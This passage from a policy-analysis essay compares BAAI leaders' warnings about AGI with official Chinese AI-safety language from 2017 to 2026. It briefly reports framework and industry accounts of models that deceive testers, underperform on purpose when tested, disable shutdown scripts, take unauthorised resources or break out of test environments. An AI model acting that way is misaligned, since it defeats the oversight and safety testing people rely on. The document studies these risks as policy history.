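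These are good reasons to build specialised tools but weaker reasons to build AGI, because a heart-scan reader does not need general intelligence, let alone superintelligence. The two overlap somewhat, since the brain-signal model uses the same next-token method as Emu. But BAAI could keep applying the method to medicine without trying to make it general.

Even large benefits do not settle whether to build AGI now or later. Let *B* be the benefit if AGI goes well and *L* the loss if it ends in catastrophe. Suppose that waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe from *p* to *q* but costs *d* in delayed benefits. Building now is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, and building later is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* − *d*. Waiting is better when

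(*p* − *q*)(*B* + *L*) > *d*.

If *B* and *L* are both 100 and waiting lowers the risk from 10% to 8%, waiting is worth a loss of up to 4, or 4% of the benefit. A higher *B* makes the left side larger, so Huang's high hopes do not by themselves favour going ahead now. Delay can also do harm, because people who are ill now may die before a treatment arrives, and that harm may also grow with *B*.

Huang has not published an estimate of any of these quantities, so his argument for going ahead depends on a judgement that waiting would reduce the danger only slightly or have large drawbacks. His belief that nobody can stop the process would support the first possibility, since a pause that nobody followed would not reduce the danger.

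### Too weak to be dangerous

The best defence of BAAI's present conduct is that its models could not cause the catastrophe its leaders describe. Emu3.5 makes pictures and short videos. People can misuse it for fraud or propaganda, and BAAI cannot recall it because the weights are free to download from Hugging Face. But nothing in the model's published results suggests it could escape human control.

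Much of the evidence for this defence comes from Wang, though he has not made the argument himself. In June 2026 he said world models were still at an early stage and stressed that Physis was only version 0.1. He also said that robots lacked generality and that household robots would take a long time to mature. He was explaining how much work remained, not reassuring people about safety. Huang's claim that AGI already exists to some extent slightly weakens the defence, although he was talking about large models in general.

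Small, specialised models can also be dangerous. Concordia AI counts specialised systems among its frontier risks if they work in a dangerous field, such as bioengineering. BAAI's drug-discovery model belongs to that broad field, because it predicts how proteins fold and how strongly other molecules bind to them. Finding a drug is different from designing a toxin, and the model may be of little use to an attacker. But BAAI's harmful-protein agent shows that the institute takes misuse in this area seriously, so it cannot treat all of its models as harmless just because they are small.

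The defence that today's models are weak will also stop holding if BAAI succeeds. BAAI aims to find the route to AGI and prove that it works, and Wang expects world models to bring a major upheaval in AI within five to ten years. A leader who relied on this defence would need to decide in advance which abilities would make the next model too dangerous to release. The red lines that Huang, Zhang and Wang signed in 2024 are a start, but BAAI would still have to turn them into tests that its own models must pass before release.

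## How the leaders' words compare with official Chinese policy language

The Chinese government has asked for "controllable" AI since 2017, but for years its documents were mostly about developing the technology and contained little about how people might lose control of it. BAAI's leaders were more specific and more alarming. Huang Tiejun signed a call for a pause in 2023, and Zhang Hongjiang warned of human extinction in 2024. None of the main official texts goes as far on either point, though by the end of 2026 officials had matched the leaders' positions on several other points.

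### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

The State Council issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017, sixteen months before BAAI opened. It aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), and asked officials to watch its effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The plan did not name human survival as a long-term concern.

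The word "controllable" doesn't specify who is in control or what might take control away. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2024) argues that senior leaders mostly used such phrases about national security and sovereign control over AI. A government can worry about foreign control of its AI without worrying that humans will lose control of it altogether. Sheehan finds the first hint of concern about losing human control in September 2021, when an expert committee of the science ministry asked for AI to be "always under human control".

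Xi Jinping used nearly the same phrase when he introduced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023, which gave the phrase the leadership's approval. Under the initiative, countries should also put "equal emphasis on development and security" and stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. It doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, though BAAI had included superintelligence in the Beijing AI Principles four years earlier.

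In July 2024 the Party's leaders decided to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears near others on food, drugs and biosecurity, so Sheehan interprets it as referring to large threats to the public. The follow-up was less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research into the safety of frontier models.

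That September, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published its first *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Its list of future risks included AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from people. Huang, Zhang and Wang Zhongyuan had signed red lines against self-copying and power-seeking six months earlier.

Senior politicians were usually vaguer than the academy's leaders. According to MIRI, Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China announced that July, describes the opportunities and risks of AI as unprecedented. Most of its points concern innovation, infrastructure, data and cooperation. The one on safety includes proposals for risk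 testing, graded management and shared information about threats.

Xi went further on 17 July 2026, in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that Xinhua published in full. He asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation MIRI uses. In DigiChina's *Forum* of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. In January he had raised it in relation to future technologies in general.

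### Self-improvement and deception in the 2026 framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most detailed official account of the danger. The committee wrote it under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and released it on 14 September, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

In the preface, the drafters describe AI that optimises itself and improves recursively (自我递归提升), and warn that the speed and direction of progress may exceed what people can foresee and control. The 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote describes the same mechanism, but TC260 treats it as something that has begun, using the verb phrase 已显现出 ("has already shown"). A summary above Thorbecke's (2026) newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, uses the weaker phrase "may show a self-accelerating trend".

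TC260 is just as direct about deception in the framework, warning that models may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, performed worse on purpose after recognising a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. Huang and his co-authors had reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by reasoning about future machines.

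Two months later *Qiushi* printed a stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also wrote that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, some Chinese readers understand the term as a looser "intelligence burst".

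The warning is one sentence in a long article. Qing gives much more space to faked recordings, attacks on water and power systems, poor countries' lack of computing power, and unnamed countries that restrict exports.

### Equal weight and a "first priority"

Officials use two set phrases, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全) and giving the two "equal weight" (发展和安全并重). In both, the word translated as "security", *anquan*, covers everything from loss of control over AI to political stability.

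Framework 3.0 shows how unequal the balance between development and security can be. In one sentence of principles, TC260 gives the two equal weight, but also calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and risk prevention the "starting point and end point" (出发点和落脚点) of its work. These cannot all be literal rankings. The 2024 framework used the same wording. TC260 has since greatly expanded its account of the dangers but has not changed the order of its aims.

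The sentence makes more sense if development is the goal and security is a limit on how to pursue it. Let *D* be the benefits of a policy and *R* its risk. Officials would then choose the policy with the highest *D* among those for which

*R* ≤ *R*max,

where *R*max is the most risk they will accept. Suppose policy A has a benefit of 100 and a risk of 3, and policy B has a benefit of 60 and a risk of 1. With a limit of 5, officials choose A. With a limit of 2 they have to choose B, although development is still their first priority. The limit therefore matters more than the order of the words. TC260's principles require measures against risks to "human survival and development", but give no figure for how much of that risk is too much.

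Other wording suggests the limit is not very tight. In his July speech, Xi put open, innovative development first among his four proposals and risk awareness second. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, cites a researcher at a government-linked institute who said that regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision, give AI developers room to make and correct mistakes. That is sensible when mistakes are small and reversible, but it is a poor rule for the risks to human survival that appear in the same framework.

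Sheehan quotes an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," which explains the ranking better than the talk of balance does. On this view, a slowdown is dangerous because it leaves China weaker than its rivals. TC260 lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the safety risks of AI. If being cut off from technology is an *anquan* problem, then faster Chinese development also improves *anquan*, and a pause harms both.

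### Four comparisons

| Source | Extinction | Where the danger lies | Pause or ban | First aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | Not named | Jobs, ethics and security | None | Development |
| 2023 Initiative | Not named | Misuse and weak human control | None | "Equal emphasis" |
| 2025 Action Plan | Not named | General risks of the technology | None | Mostly development |
| Xi, July 2026 | Not named | Loss of control and misuse | None | Innovation listed first |
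| Framework 3.0 | Risks to "human survival" | The technology and its misuse, in detail | No general pause | Innovation as "first priority" |
| Qing, November 2026 | Threat to "human survival" | The technology and its misuse | "Red lines", no pause | Development and security together |
| Huang | "Catastrophic" outcome, in a joint paper | Mostly the technology | Signed the 2023 pause letter | Building, with stronger defences |
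| Zhang | Named in 2024 | The technology and its misuse | Red lines and certification | Building, with more safety spending |
| Wang | "Existential" risk, in a joint statement | Unreliable robots; more in joint statements | Red lines | Building |

Zhang went furthest beyond official wording in March 2024, when he used the word for extinction, 灭绝. Qing's phrase, 威胁人类生存, means "threaten human survival", which implies that extinction is possible. By November 2026 the leaders' words and official language still differed, mostly in vocabulary, but *Qiushi* printed its warning 32 months after Zhang's.

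The leaders' early statements also differed from official ones about the source of the danger. In 2021 Huang and his co-authors worried most about what a machine might do for its own reasons, whereas officials were mainly concerned with the people who own or misuse AI. That difference had almost disappeared by September 2026. TC260's framework warns that an agent with a legitimate task could decide on its own to attack a computer system. Ten days later, Zhang told Yicai that he was most frightened by models that cause harm without any malice from their makers. He may have taken the point from the framework, or he and its drafters may have drawn the same lesson from that summer's break-ins.

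The gap between the leaders and officials on a pause has hardly changed. Huang's signature in 2023 is still the only confirmed support from a BAAI leader for a general halt to frontier training, and officials have proposed nothing similar. Qing calls for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, a term also used in the statement Huang, Zhang and Wang endorsed in Beijing in 2024. That statement listed five specific red lines, but Qing lists none and, in the same passage, asks for reasonable room for industry to experiment. TC260 calls only for more study of common rules for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险).

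The leaders mostly agree with the government on whether development or safety should come first. Huang wants to build first and explain later, and Zhang defends rapid scaling. BAAI also helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose Chinese name puts development before safety. Wang's main worry, that robots will misjudge the physical world and hurt someone, matches a section of Framework 3.0 on "embodied" AI, where TC260 warns of faulty perception, bad decisions by the underlying model and injuries to people.

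Zhang departs more sharply from official policy language on sovereignty. In September 2026 he said that national interests should give way when human survival is at risk. Qing wants countries to respect each sovereign state's right to choose how it governs AI, and opposes imposing a single model of regulation. Both call for international cooperation, but under Zhang's version a government could have to accept limits it does not want.

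### What officials mean by safety

In 2024, Sheehan saw growing evidence that Chinese scientists and officials share foreign concerns about extreme risks, though he left open which risks the leadership had in mind. Later texts support his view. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some may read the passage as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the passage doesn't call for slowing down.

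Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, warned in 2025 against assuming that both sides mean the same thing by "AI safety". He examined a standard that the Cyberspace Administration released that March. It requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, and covers 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. Colville then asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave stock replies about the government's good work and named no programme.

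This is strong evidence about what Chinese regulators test, and it complicates one of Zhang's requests. In 2024 he wanted every model to pass a safety certification before release. Chinese law already requires public chatbots to pass an official review, but a model could do very well on Colville's 2,000 questions and still deceive its testers or break into a server. Certification would help with Zhang's worry only if it tested for that kind of behavior.

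A state can censor chatbots and also fear losing control of them, so Colville's evidence doesn't show that officials ignore runaway AI. He also wrote before Framework 3.0, which has long passages on deceptive and disobedient models. Those passages have less force than the rules he described. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is guidance, not law, although regulators can use it as a yardstick. An official from the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre told 央视新闻 that China still needed to fill gaps in its routine testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components.

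Arcesati accepts that Xi's "loss of control" probably means AI systems that go wrong, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about misalignment. In DigiChina she points out that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. To her, an essay published in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power.

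Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group reads the same speech as a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", because leaders used to leave safety for the end of their remarks. She thinks officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and now have more reason to engage with it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects stricter testing before release but notes that Xi also renewed China's commitment to open-source AI. That commitment makes safety harder to ensure, since TC260 itself warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot update every copy.

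Arcesati's doubt was reasonable in July. Since November, it has been harder to apply to official writing as a whole, because Qing's warning about AI developing unexpected goals is close to a definition of misalignment. Xi did not write that sentence, though, and neither the speech nor the article binds any developer. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Someone can hold that view and still fear loss of control.

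### How political limits affect the evidence

Chinese experts can speak more freely where the leadership has not settled on a view. Logogram adds that a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message because they were told to, whether or not they agree with it. A statement that matches policy is therefore weaker evidence of what the speaker believes than one that goes beyond it.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose 90% of scientists who worry about AI would say in public that it must stay under human control, and so would 80% of those who do not worry. Hearing a scientist say this multiplies the odds that he is worried by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. If 20% of the worried scientists but only 2% of the others would name human extinction at a state forum, hearing a scientist do so multiplies the odds by 10.

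Readers can learn very little from silence on a settled question, because nearly everyone stays quiet whatever they believe. Suppose 5% of scientists who favour a pause would say so publicly, and 1% of the rest would too. A scientist's silence then multiplies the odds that they favour a pause by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96.

By this reasoning, Zhang's 2024 speech is stronger evidence than his 2026 interview, because by late 2026 TC260 had already written about risks to human survival and Xi had spoken of loss of control. Repeating such a warning had become safer, and after Xi's speech the head of a state-backed institute might feel obliged to mention risk. The details Zhang gave in 2026 are still useful, because he could have repeated the official language without explaining which kind of model frightens him most.

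Because of the same change, Wang could have discussed loss of control in the government's own words by the time of his November 2026 interview. His silence on the subject is therefore slightly more informative, and it suggests a difference in interests more than fear of censorship.

Huang's case is harder to judge. He signed the pause letter seven months before Xi announced the 2023 Initiative, when official policy on frontier AI was less developed. His 2025 preference for stronger shields closely fits the official formula. He may have changed his mind, or he may have voiced only the part of his opinion that was easy to express. His older belief that nobody can stop AI's progress could also explain the preference without any official pressure.

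### Speaking first does not show influence

BAAI's leaders raised several dangers before officials did, but that does not show that officials learned of them from BAAI. It is possible, since experts plainly help to shape official texts. Sheehan writes that senior academics often have a stronger voice in Chinese policy than their American counterparts, because the government consults them and appoints them to advisory bodies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Framework 2.0, the 2025 edition, as an account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. However, the published record does not identify BAAI's leaders as the source of these warnings.

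Gao Wen, Huang's co-author on the 2021 paper, led a Politburo study session on AI in 2018. As of 2024 he was the only scientist to have done so, according to Sheehan. The session took place about three years before the paper, so Gao could not have been presenting its argument there.

Officials also had other sources. Bostrom's book was available to them, as it was to Huang. China joined the declaration on frontier risks at the 2023 summit in Britain, and Lu suggests that China's leaders want to show foreign audiences that they have the same concerns. TC260 cites industry reports, not Chinese warnings, for its passage on models that resist shutdown and mislead testers. The July attack on Hugging Face probably influenced the September framework, but it is unlikely to have prompted Xi's speech, because he spoke the same week and had already raised loss of control in January.

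Similar wording isn't enough to show that BAAI's leaders influenced official language, especially for a term like "intelligence explosion", which researchers abroad had used for decades before Huang and his co-authors did. A BAAI draft that officials adopted, or an official who credited Huang or Zhang, would be much better evidence.
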